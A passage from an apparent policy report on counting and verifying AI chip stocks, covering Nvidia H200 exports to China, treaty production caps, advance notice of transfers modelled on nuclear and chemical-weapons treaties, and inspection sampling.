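The easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so officials can conveniently count the chips there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. When they arrive in the United States, they face a 25 percent tariff, and an independent laboratory tests a sample. Direct exports from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial.

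#### What Nvidia has sold

H200 sales to China started slowly. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Washington has approved ten buyers, which could buy a million chips in total if each had the full allowance.

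Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this total covers all licensed Hopper products, so H200 sales may be lower. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but did not give a reason.

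China's limit seems to have mattered more than the US limit. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. CNA also cites an earlier press report suggesting that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total because it wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors.

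These figures are hard to reconcile. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 on China's unofficial market in late October, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price was roughly $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and even at $20,000 it would buy only 120,000. The stockpile is at least five times as large. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the revenue for some of the chips, other sellers may have supplied some, or the estimate may be wrong. Outsiders cannot determine what explains the gap, but an authority could if it had serial numbers and monthly stock reports.

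The two governments would also count the stockpile differently. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so chips exported there under licence should count towards the 50 percent limit even if Beijing never admits them to the mainland. If all 600,000 chips were exported under such licences, US customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s for Nvidia to comply with the limit.

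Chinese companies can also buy products that the ratio does not cover. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. Assuming each card has a TPP of 2,000, three million would total 6 billion, equal to about 380,000 H100s. The cards would be less convenient for training a large model than the same capacity in H200s, but they could still run models for users.

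### MIRI's cap on production

The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents applies to what anyone can keep outside monitored facilities, not to the total stock inside them. Article VI also allows a cap on the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Scher and colleagues already want officials to track every new chip through the concentrated supply chain, so officials could use the same count to enforce a cap.

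How strict a cap would be depends on how long chips last. If production and service life stay constant, the stock eventually levels off at:

stock = yearly production × average service life

About 10 million H100-equivalents reached customers in 2025. If production stayed at that level and chips lasted three to six years, the world's stock would level off at 30 to 60 million, two to four times the 15 million sold by early 2026. To hold the stock at 15 million, officials would have to limit production to 2.5 to 5 million a year, a quarter to a half of the 2025 figure. Even if production stopped completely, most existing chips would keep working for several years.

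A production cap is relatively easy to enforce at a few large factories. But it does not determine who receives the chips, so one country or company could buy most of the output even if the cap slowed growth in the global chip stock. Governments that care about the balance between rivals would need separate limits on stocks or exports.

### Why a fixed number drifts

Iran's 300 kg of uranium would have been about as useful to a bomb-maker in 2030 as in 2015. The effect of a chip limit changes much faster, and whether the limit loosens or tightens depends on its unit. The table compares Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, with the B200 from its successor, Blackwell. It uses Nvidia's published specifications and two hypothetical limits of 50,000 chips and 790 million TPP.

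| | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,824 | 15,824 | 36,000 |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | about 8 TB/s |
| H100-equivalents in 50,000 chips | 50,000 | 50,000 | 114,000 |
| Chips allowed by 790 million TPP | 49,900 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Total memory under that TPP limit | 4.0 million GB | 7.0 million GB | 4.0 million GB |

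A limit of 50,000 chips allows more than twice as much computing power when buyers switch from H100s to B200s, even if nobody breaks or amends the rule.

Counting in TPP removes that problem but ignores memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the limit allows equal numbers of each, although the H200 has 76 percent more memory and can read it 43 percent faster. This matters when a company runs a language model, because the chip has to read large parts of the model from memory to produce each new piece of text, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The January 2026 rule therefore requires each chip to have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, two limits that the H200 meets and the B200 exceeds.

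Better algorithms weaken a TPP limit even if the hardware never changes. If algorithms improved threefold each year, officials would after three years have to cut a limit of 790 million TPP to about 29 million, or roughly 1,850 H100s, to keep its effect constant. Chip owners would not welcome such a cut, and officials would have trouble proving it was necessary because the rate of improvement is uncertain.

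Under the 50 percent ratio, Nvidia's allowance for China grows with US demand. If US customers have received 1.2 million H200s, Nvidia can send 600,000 to China. If they buy another 400,000, the allowance rises to 800,000. Because the rule counts all sales since the product's launch, the allowance never falls, even after American companies scrap their H200s. It stops growing when they switch to newer models.

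The limit on chip quality falls further behind the best available hardware over time. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But political pressure can move the limit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that President Trump has suggested allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, when those chips are no longer the most advanced. If the same ratio then applied to the B200, US sales of 1.2 million would permit exports of 600,000, equal to about 1.4 million H100s. This policy would keep China behind the United States but let China's total computing power grow rapidly.

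Regular revision can correct drift if the revision procedure works. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on gases the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, and the decision binds all members. The MIRI draft requires unanimity for a lasting change, so either founding state could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to agree.

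### The case for limiting breakout

The main argument for a ceiling is that it slows breakout, which is a fast move from compliance to a prohibited capability using stocks that a party built up legally. Negotiators used this reasoning with Iran. The United States estimated that the 300 kg limit on enriched uranium, together with limits on centrifuges, increased the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

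For a similar calculation with chips, suppose a state expels inspectors and begins a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban. At the speed the draft assumes, this takes about 11.7 million H100-days. Halving the state's stock of chips doubles the time needed. If the state could use all its chips together, it would need little more than a day with 10 million H100-equivalents, 12 days with one million, and almost four months with 100,000.

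Other governments can use that time to respond. If they need 30 days to be sure of the violation and another 60 to act, they should limit each side to about 130,000 H100-equivalents. The main advantage of this approach is that it works even if nobody can verify what the chips are doing.

Such a ceiling would have to be drastic. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than thirteen times the limit in the example. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, 90 days of warning would shrink to 30. A ceiling high enough to leave today's AI industry intact would therefore give almost no protection against a run of this size, although it could still prevent much larger ones.

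#### Unequal starting stocks

Five US companies own roughly 11 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty allowed each country 5 million, these companies would have to give up more than half of theirs, while a country with one million could legally expand fivefold. A freeze at existing levels would avoid the cuts but make the US lead permanent, which China would have little reason to accept.

The Washington Naval Treaty shows the risk of unequal limits. It allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. The Montreal Protocol handled inequality more successfully. It based each state's limits on its own past consumption and gave developing countries more time. That was easier because every state's limit would eventually fall to zero. Governments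 that expect AI chips to remain useful would have to agree on a permanent balance between them.

A ceiling on stocks would also require deciding whose stock a chip belongs to. H200s that Chinese companies keep outside the mainland would count under a limit based on ownership but not under one based on location. Neither limit would count rented chips.

#### Chinese production

An export ceiling controls only the import term of the Montreal formula. Huawei and other Chinese companies design their own AI chips, and US limits on Nvidia do not restrict how many of these chips China can make. Suppose China imports chips equal to 200,000 H100s in a year and produces the equivalent of another 800,000. Halving the imports would reduce the total added that year by only 10 percent. If domestic production were 50,000, the same cut would reduce the total by 40 percent. The effect of an export limit therefore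 depends on China's domestic production, which the exporting government does not control and may not know.

Tight limits could also encourage Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers, as Beijing already wants them to do. Supporters of H200 sales made this argument in Washington. The argument is less persuasive while China itself restricts imports, because raising the US limit cannot force Beijing to let the chips in. Controls on chipmaking equipment might slow domestic production, but a binding limit on China's total stock would need China's agreement.

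#### Buying before the limit starts

A ceiling that governments announce in advance gives companies a reason to buy early. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter US controls. Even without extra buying, the stock would keep growing during a long delay. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, it increases by about 80 percent in six months, so a treaty that took effect six months after signature would begin with far more chips than its negotiators had counted.

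A treaty that limited only chips inside a country's borders would also fail to cover a reserve like the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. They are outside the mainland, but Beijing could admit them with an administrative decision. Together they could perform the 10²⁷ operations in the breakout example in about 20 days.

The AI Diffusion Rule addressed early buying by counting exports against country allocations from 13 January 2025, four months before companies had to comply. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, used 1986 as its base year, so a company could not raise its country's baseline by producing more during the final negotiations. A chip treaty could likewise base its limits on stocks at a date before the talks began. Officials would then need manufacturers' past sales records, because a count on the day of signature would include chips that companies had bought in anticipation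 of the limits.

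## Advance notice of transfers

Advance notice applies after a sale is agreed but before the chips ship, whereas inventory reports and ceilings cover chips that someone already owns. Officials use the word "notification" for several different arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if nobody answers the notice.

| Arrangement | If nobody answers | What the recipient of the notice gains |
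|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | The shipment leaves on the planned date | Time to inspect |
| Notice with a waiting period | The shipment leaves when the period ends | Time to object |
| Prior approval | The shipment stays where it is | A veto |

The choice between a waiting period and prior approval also determines who bears the burden of a slow agency. If an understaffed agency receives 200 notices a day under a waiting period, most shipments will leave unexamined. Under prior approval, the same agency eventually examines every shipment, but companies have to wait.

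### What the treaties require

For nuclear material, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* requires only notice. After the parties sign a contract to export more than one effective kilogram, the state normally notifies the agency at least two weeks before the material is packed. One effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium, 400 kg of uranium at 5 percent enrichment, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Shipments to the same state within three months count together, so splitting a consignment doesn't avoid the duty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes the duty on to companies, and its *Circumstances requiring advance notification* counts shipments together over a similar period of 90 days.

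The notice identifies the material, its expected quantity and composition, the destination, the place and dates of packing, and the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival. A form from the Swiss Federal Office of Energy also has fields for the number of items, the type of container and the means of transport. With this information, inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, measure the material and seal the containers, but the agreement does not allow their work to delay the shipment. The importing state must also give notice, no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material, so that inspectors can be there when the containers are opened.

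The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about quantity, because its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, in any amount. Both the sending and the receiving state must notify the convention's secretariat at least 30 days in advance, so it receives two accounts of each planned transfer. The receiving state may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Within 90 days after the end of every year, each state must also declare the quantity, recipient and purpose of all its transfers that year. The only exception to the 30-day notice is for transfers of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical diagnosis, which states may report at the time of transfer.

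The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. PART 710* requires American companies to give 45 days' notice of a transfer, which leaves the government about two weeks to prepare its own notification to the secretariat before the treaty deadline.

Under New START, each country had to notify the other 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory and entered the accounts, according to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty. The notice included the missile's type, its unique identifier and the factory's coordinates. Two days were enough because the other country could watch the exit by satellite. Most other changes, including a missile's move from one base to another, only had to be reported within five days afterwards.

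Chips reach a similar point when they leave the packaging plant or the server assembler. But a satellite can't identify processors inside a lorry, so a chip agency would have to send an inspector. 48 hours' notice would rarely be enough for that.

### Matching the notice with two reports

An advance notice describes a planned transfer. To find out whether the transfer took place as planned, an agency needs the sender to report what left and the receiver to report what arrived. The notice and both reports should list the same chips.

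If an advance notice has no matching dispatch report, the buyer may have cancelled, and the chips should still be in the sender's building. A dispatch report without a receipt suggests that the chips were lost or stolen on the way. If a receiver reports chips that no sender has reported, someone has either shipped them without declaring them or made a clerical mistake.

In nuclear accounting, a shipper/receiver difference is the gap between the quantity the sender reports and the quantity the receiver reports. For chips, this difference should be zero because both sides can count them exactly.

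INFCIRC/153 also requires the two states to agree on when responsibility passes between them, so that one of them is always responsible for material in transit. Chips need the same rule because otherwise, if a pallet disappeared from an airport warehouse in a third country, the seller could say it had shipped the chips and the buyer could say it had never received them.

#### A shipment of 5,000 chips

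Suppose a chip agency requires 14 days' notice of a transfer, a dispatch report within a day of departure and a receipt report within two days of arrival, each listing serial numbers. On 1 March an assembler in Taiwan gives notice that it will send 5,000 H100s, in 625 eight-chip servers, to a data centre in Malaysia.

| Day | What should happen | What would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assembler files the notice with 5,000 serial numbers, the buyer, the address and the route | A serial number belongs to a chip registered elsewhere or certified as destroyed |
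| 3 | The data centre confirms the order | It has ordered nothing, or expects only 4,000 chips |
| 10 | An inspector tests a sample and seals the crates | A casing holds a dead processor or a different model |
| 14 | The servers leave | The dispatch report and the notice list different serial numbers |
| 17 | The servers arrive | A seal is broken |
| 19 | The receipt report is due | The report is missing, or lists fewer than 5,000 chips |
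| 90 | The next full register is due | Some chips are absent, although nobody gave notice of moving them |

The alarm on day 3 is the most useful because the chips haven't left yet. Smugglers may use a front company or falsely use a real company's name, and requiring confirmation from the data centre would expose the false use of a name. A notice that both the exporting and receiving governments had to sign could also reveal import problems before shipping. It might have done so for Nvidia's H200s, which piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld import approval.

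Suppose instead that the receipt report lists 4,960 chips, 40 fewer than were shipped. On day 19 the agency knows which five servers are missing and who last had them. Forty H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, so investigators have time to look for them. If the whole consignment were stolen, the thief could perform that many operations in about 2.3 days.

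The reporting deadline therefore matters more for large shipments. Under the nuclear timetable, the receiver could report a March delivery as late as 30 April, 41 days after the deadline in this example. In that time, 5,000 H100s could perform more than seventeen times the computation the limit allows.

Matching works only on transfers that at least one party has declared truthfully. If the assembler and the data centre agree to lie, all three documents can match while the chips go elsewhere, and only someone who opens the crates or visits the racks will notice.

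### MIRI's 14-day clause

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. The Coalition Technical Body must approve the transfer before it proceeds, and inspectors may observe it. For international shipments, both states coordinate with the body on the route, custody and receipt.

A separate article softens this with a presumption of approval for chip transfers within or between member states, though sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. But either founding member can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would therefore let China block an American company from moving servers from Ohio to Texas, and let the United States do the same to a company in Shanghai.

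The draft has no deadline for the body's decision, so an unanswered request would leave the chips in the warehouse indefinitely. The clause also has no minimum quantity, so it would cover a single processor. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip, so they would probably need to add a threshold.

If 5,000 H100s can exceed the draft's training limit in less than three days, notice alone gives an agency very little protection when chips are going to an unmonitored building. The case for a veto is much weaker when chips move between two declared data centres that inspectors already monitor. Notice should be enough for those transfers, and approval should be required only for shipments to new sites and non-members. This would also remove most of the opportunities for one rival to obstruct the other's ordinary business.

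The cost of a waiting period depends on whether it starts before or after the chips are finished. If each of the roughly 10 million H100-equivalents delivered in 2025 had sat in a warehouse for 14 days after production, about 380,000 would have been idle at any moment. They would have been worth about $12 billion at the roughly $31,000 per chip that Scher and colleagues assume. Sellers could avoid most of this cost by giving notice while the chips are still in production, as long as the buyer doesn't change at the last minute.

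### The US exception for notified chips

The United States already has an advance notice system for some AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits on sales to China and created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exception lets a company export certain controlled chips without applying for an individual licence if it meets certain conditions, mainly that it notifies BIS at least 25 calendar days before the export.

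According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the exception covers sales to China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. It excludes the fastest chips made or marketed for data centres, which leaves somewhat slower data-centre chips and fast chips for other uses, such as gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

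#### What the notice contains

The exporter must give the chip's TPP and its performance density, which is roughly the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It also supplies a data sheet showing how the maker designed and markets the product, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement*. One notice can cover up to six items but only one consignee and one end user, and BIS returns any notice that names more than one end user. A distributor may not be a party to the notice. The exporter must also name the other parties and state the shipment's volume and value.

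Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* quotes BIS as saying that it will require a licence application for "any notifications that raise concerns", for example about the quantity or the end user. For this reason, BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips. Its approval of a notification applies only to the exporter that filed it, so two companies selling the same chip must each send a notice.

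If BIS agrees, it issues a number that the exporter must enter in its electronic customs declaration. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C67 ((NAC) (Notification required)) and C68* (2024), a bulletin on the filing system, states that the system rejects a declaration that uses the code for notified chips but lacks this number. This makes NAC closer to prior approval with a target date than to simple notice. The number is also a good model for an inventory system, because it connects the planned sale with the actual shipment in the government's records. However, NAC still lacks a report from the receiver, and the notice goes only to the US government, so it gives China no information about American chips.

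#### Its status since November 2026

The NAC exception seems to remain in force. An August 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 740* still lists it in section 740.8. The November 2026 rule on remote access amends part 740, but the bureau does not list ending NAC among the main changes it announces.

The rule probably still narrows the exception. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 text, exporters can't use NAC for most shipments that need a licence under part 744, which covers forbidden end uses and users. The bureau put its new remote-access control in that part. Unless the rule also changed this limit on NAC, an exporter that knows a data centre will provide Chinese customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP must apply for a licence, even if the chips qualify for notice.

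#### Evidence of use

There is little public evidence of how often companies use NAC. BIS expected several exporters to send notices for the same chip, and the customs system has had a code for such shipments since March 2024, but neither fact shows how many notices BIS received or refused.

Nvidia's products suggest that sellers prefer to keep their chips below the control thresholds. A data-centre chip is controlled at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if its performance density is high enough. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a density just below the level that would trigger the control, so it needed neither notice nor a licence until the US government imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025. Nvidia also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, reducing the TPP from 5,300 to about 4,700 to put it below the limit of 4,800.

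If advance notice depended only on the speed of each chip, companies could sell unlimited numbers of chips below the threshold without notice. A rule meant to track computing power has to combine the threshold for chip speed with one for the total shipment.

### Bills on notice to Congress

Some members of Congress want to receive notice themselves. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would treat exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to inform the responsible committees before licensing a sale, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by passing a joint resolution.

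The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. It then needed to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The 30 days would give Congress time to object but only a weak power to stop a sale, because the president can veto a joint resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Members would still learn about a sale before it happened, in time to question officials, hold hearings and pressure the company.

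Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons proposed a different kind of notice in the SAFE Chips Act, also of December 2025. For 30 months, it would bar licences for chips faster than those China could already buy. After that, the Commerce Department would have to brief Congress a month before changing the rules, but wouldn't have to notify it of individual sales.

A notice to Congress would be a useful extra record for chip accounts, but it would be too coarse for matching. A single licence may cover 100,000 chips that leave in dozens of shipments over several months, and the committees would see only the licence.

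### Cases that a notice rule can miss

#### Resale inside a country

Chips sold within a country do not cross a border, the obvious place for officials to check them, and the US system does not require advance notice of these sales. *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) explains that in 2024 BIS moved transfers within China from NAC to a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which requires no notice. A Chinese company can therefore receive 1,000 eligible chips after a 25-day review and sell them to another Chinese company the following week without notifying BIS. Restrictions on end users still apply, but BIS has to learn of the sale some other way.

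Treaties usually accept reports after the fact for domestic movements. Nuclear operators report these in monthly inventory changes, and states report a yearly figure under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But used servers have an active resale market, whereas plutonium and sarin rarely change owners within a country. The MIRI draft is unusual in covering domestic and international transfers equally. A less burdensome rule could require advance notice when chips go to a new owner or an undeclared site, and a report within five days when a company moves them between its own registered buildings.

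#### Chips inside foreign-made servers

Suppose eight processors are shipped from Taiwan to a server factory in Malaysia, then to a data centre in Thailand inside a finished server. The second invoice may list one server instead of eight processors. Under NAC, BIS tells exporters to assess complete computers and electronic assemblies as well as loose chips, and the notice duty covers re-exports between foreign countries. US customs declarations can reveal a missing notice only when goods leave the United States, so BIS depends on the assembler to report the shipment from Malaysia to Thailand.

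An international agency would have the same difficulty unless every notice listed the processors. With that list, the agency could match eight chips delivered to the factory with the eight chips in a server that left the factory, even though the server has a new serial number. The assembler would have to record which processor went into which server.

#### Replacement parts

If 5 percent of its chips fail each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips might need to replace 5,000 a year, or about fourteen a day. Requiring fourteen days' notice for each replacement would be unreasonable. The MIRI draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security, but an ordinary hardware fault would not qualify.

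An operator can avoid most of the problem by keeping registered spares on site. Taking a spare from the storeroom doesn't transfer it to a new site or owner, so the technician only has to update two inventory entries. The operator could then return faulty chips and restock spares in batches every two weeks, which would require about 52 notices a year instead of thousands. US export law has a separate exception for servicing and replacement parts, based on one-for-one replacement. A chip agency should adopt the same principle and ask for the serial numbers of both the old and new chips, so that operators can't easily enlarge their fleets by reporting additional chips as replacements.

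#### Rented access

A customer who rents chips over the internet receives no shipment, so an ordinary notice rule doesn't apply. A government could define a large lease as a transfer, as the United States now does for leases to Chinese customers above 12,000,000 TPP. But many cloud customers start and stop machines within minutes, and a two-week wait would end that business. Advance notice is practical for long contracts covering thousands of chips, because the parties negotiate for weeks anyway. Shorter rentals would have to be reported later, possibly after the customer has finished the work.

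### How many notices there would be

The number of notices depends on the size of shipments, which companies don't publish. For a rough estimate, assume that 10 million H100-equivalents are delivered in a year, with half arriving in shipments of 5,000, 30 percent in shipments of 500, 15 percent in shipments of 64, and 5 percent as single eight-chip servers.

| Notice required above | Notices a year | Average per day | Share of computing power covered |
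|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 3 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 7,000 | 19 | 80 percent |
| 16 | 30,400 | 83 | 95 percent |
| No minimum | 92,900 | 255 | 100 percent |

These figures cover only the final delivery. Earlier shipments from chip factory to assembler, in lots of 5,000, would add 2,000 notices at every threshold. Resales, repairs and relocations would add more.

For comparison, buzb.uz's *New START expires* reports that the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in ten years, or about 2,500 a year. Final deliveries alone would produce almost three times as many notifications a year at a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents, and about twelve times as many at the MIRI draft's threshold of sixteen. Software could match serial numbers at either scale, but inspections are the tighter constraint. An agency that visited one in ten shipments would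 make about two visits a day at a threshold of 100 and eight at a threshold of sixteen.

The higher threshold would leave 2 million H100-equivalents a year outside the system, although it appears cheaper. Even the threshold of sixteen would leave out 500,000, almost four times the stock of 130,000 that would allow 90 days' warning in the earlier breakout example. Sellers could widen the gap by splitting deliveries into exempt packages of sixteen chips or fewer. To counter this, the agency could adapt the nuclear rule on successive shipments and add up everything that one buyer and its affiliates receive within 90 days. A second package of sixteen would then require a notice.

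## Checking whether the declarations are true and complete

The people who submit registers and notices may have a reason to lie. Inspectors can check whether what was declared is correct by examining the declared chips, but they need other kinds of evidence to check whether anything was left out.

### How many chips to check

A data centre's software can list the serial numbers of 100,000 running chips within minutes. But the operator controls that software and could make it list chips that are gone. Inspectors therefore have to examine some chips themselves, and the number depends on how small a shortfall they want to detect:

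n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of declared chips, d is the number of those that are missing or fake, and β is the accepted chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of those d. If inspectors pick n of the N chips at random, each missing or fake chip has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all d are left out is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

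For 100,000 declared chips and a 5 percent chance of finding nothing, the results are:

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 percent |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 25,900 | 26 percent |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95 percent |

Baker uses a slightly different formula, which allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. It gives 298 and 2,994 checks for the first two rows.

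Small samples are therefore likely to detect large losses, but detecting small losses requires much larger samples. Repeated visits help if the chips stay missing. A single sample of 300 would probably miss a shortfall of 100 chips, but four quarterly visits with fresh samples would have a 70 percent chance of detecting it.

The same formula applies to the whole world's stock. If that stock is 15 million H100s and 11,700 are missing, enough to reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in a day, about 3,800 checks would probably reveal the loss. To detect 130 missing chips, which would need 90 days to reach the limit, inspectors would have to make about 342,000 checks every 90 days, or 1.4 million a year. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year and check another 25,000 seals. A chip agency of similar size could detect the loss of thousands of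 chips, but not hundreds.

The formula also assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently. If the operator has removed whole servers, a technician who has checked one chip in a server learns almost nothing more by checking the other seven. Suppose 1,000 chips are missing because the operator removed 125 complete servers. Checking 300 chips in 38 servers gives only a 32 percent chance of finding a missing one, while checking one chip in each of 300 servers gives 95 percent.

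### What one check involves

In Baker's procedure, inspectors pick serial numbers from the register and the operator has to show them the matching chips. An operator could claim to have just shipped the chosen chips, so Baker suggests a minimum holding period between receiving chips and sending them on. Inspectors also pick chips from the racks and look for them in the register. Meanwhile, colleagues watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips into a room the team has already searched.

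An inspector must first identify each chip. A printed serial number is easy to copy, but an H100 also contains a secret key. The inspector can send the chip a random message, have it sign the message with that key, and compare the signature with the manufacturer's records.

Next, the inspector looks for signs of tampering, such as a broken seal. One simple method, mentioned by Harack and colleagues, is to glue glitter to the hardware and photograph it. The flakes set in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce, so a later photograph can show whether someone has replaced the label or opened the case.

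Finally, the inspector runs a standard calculation and times it. A dead processor fails, and a slower chip takes too long. This test confirms that the chip performs like an H100 but does not reveal everything inside it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the chip to monitor its own use, but an inventory only needs to establish that the chip is present, genuine and working.

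If each check takes ten minutes, five inspectors can complete 300 checks in a little over a day and 2,950 in about two and a half weeks of work. Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to inspect every chip in the world frequently. They propose that inspectors check a data centre fully when it enters the system, then return for random checks and after major maintenance.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends reserving on-site inspections for high-risk exports because they take export officials so much labour. An auditor could instead direct a video tour of the data centre, which costs less, but the operator could stage the tour or use AI to generate false footage.

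### Comparing production with declarations

Inspectors choose which chips to test from the operator's list, so a chip missing from the list cannot be sampled, however many they test. Iraq's reactor fuel passed inspection before 1991 because inspectors were likewise checking only what had been declared. Harack and colleagues describe this as an unequal burden of proof, because a state can easily show that it has a chip but has great difficulty showing that it has no others.

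Their partial answer is that the supply of chips is finite. If an agency knows how many chips factories have made, it can calculate how many could be hidden:

undeclared chips = chips made − certified destructions − declared chips

The more chips the agency can account for, the smaller any secret stock can be. This works like the nuclear balance equation, except that the main uncertainty for chips is in production rather than in measurements of the stock.

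Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would have officials monitor production from the manufacture of fast memory and processors onward, following each chip through testing, packaging, sale and installation in a declared cluster. A factory that officials could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to monitor the exits of certain factories for thirteen years and to weigh, or sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are harder to recognise from the outside than missiles. Scher and colleagues would identify AI chips by their large amount of fast memory and their specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic.

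#### A year's output

Suppose a factory makes 20,000 silicon wafers of one AI chip in a year, and each wafer has room for 60 chips. That is 1.2 million possible chips, but many will have defects. The share that works is called the yield, and manufacturers guard this figure closely. The table compares several ways to estimate the output.

| Evidence | Count | Working chips it implies |
|---|---|---|
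| Wafers, with a yield of 60 to 70 percent | 20,000 | 720,000 to 840,000 |
| Memory stacks, five per chip | 4.1 million | At most 820,000 |
| Packaged chips that pass the final test | 790,000 | 790,000 |
| Chips in registers or certified as destroyed | 780,000 | 780,000 |

Inspectors could not detect the missing 10,000 chips from the wafer count alone, because the uncertainty in yield leaves a range of 120,000 chips. Even if they knew the yield to within one percentage point either way, the range would be 24,000. The packaging plant's count is much more useful because it covers finished chips. If 790,000 passed the test and only 780,000 reached a register, someone has to explain the missing 10,000.

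The memory count is a check on the packaging plant's reported output. Memory comes from different companies, often in another country, so a packager that under-reported its output would also have to explain its unused memory. Here, there is enough memory for 30,000 more chips than the plant reported. Some stacks may still be in storage, and others may have been lost when packaging failed. Inspectors would need to count the stored stacks and supervise the destruction of rejects, because the plant could otherwise report chips as defective after sending them elsewhere.

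#### Past sales

Those methods cover only new production. For older chips, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Domestic authorities would see the full records, while international inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues expect even secret government projects to have bought most of their chips through traceable channels.

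Company records should be far more accurate than outside estimates, but even a small percentage error could leave many chips unaccounted for. Suppose the world's stock is 15 million H100-equivalents according to these records, give or take 2 percent, and inspectors can account for 14.9 million. The hidden stock could then be anywhere from zero to 400,000. Checking the declared chips more carefully would not narrow that range.

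### Baker's layers of detection

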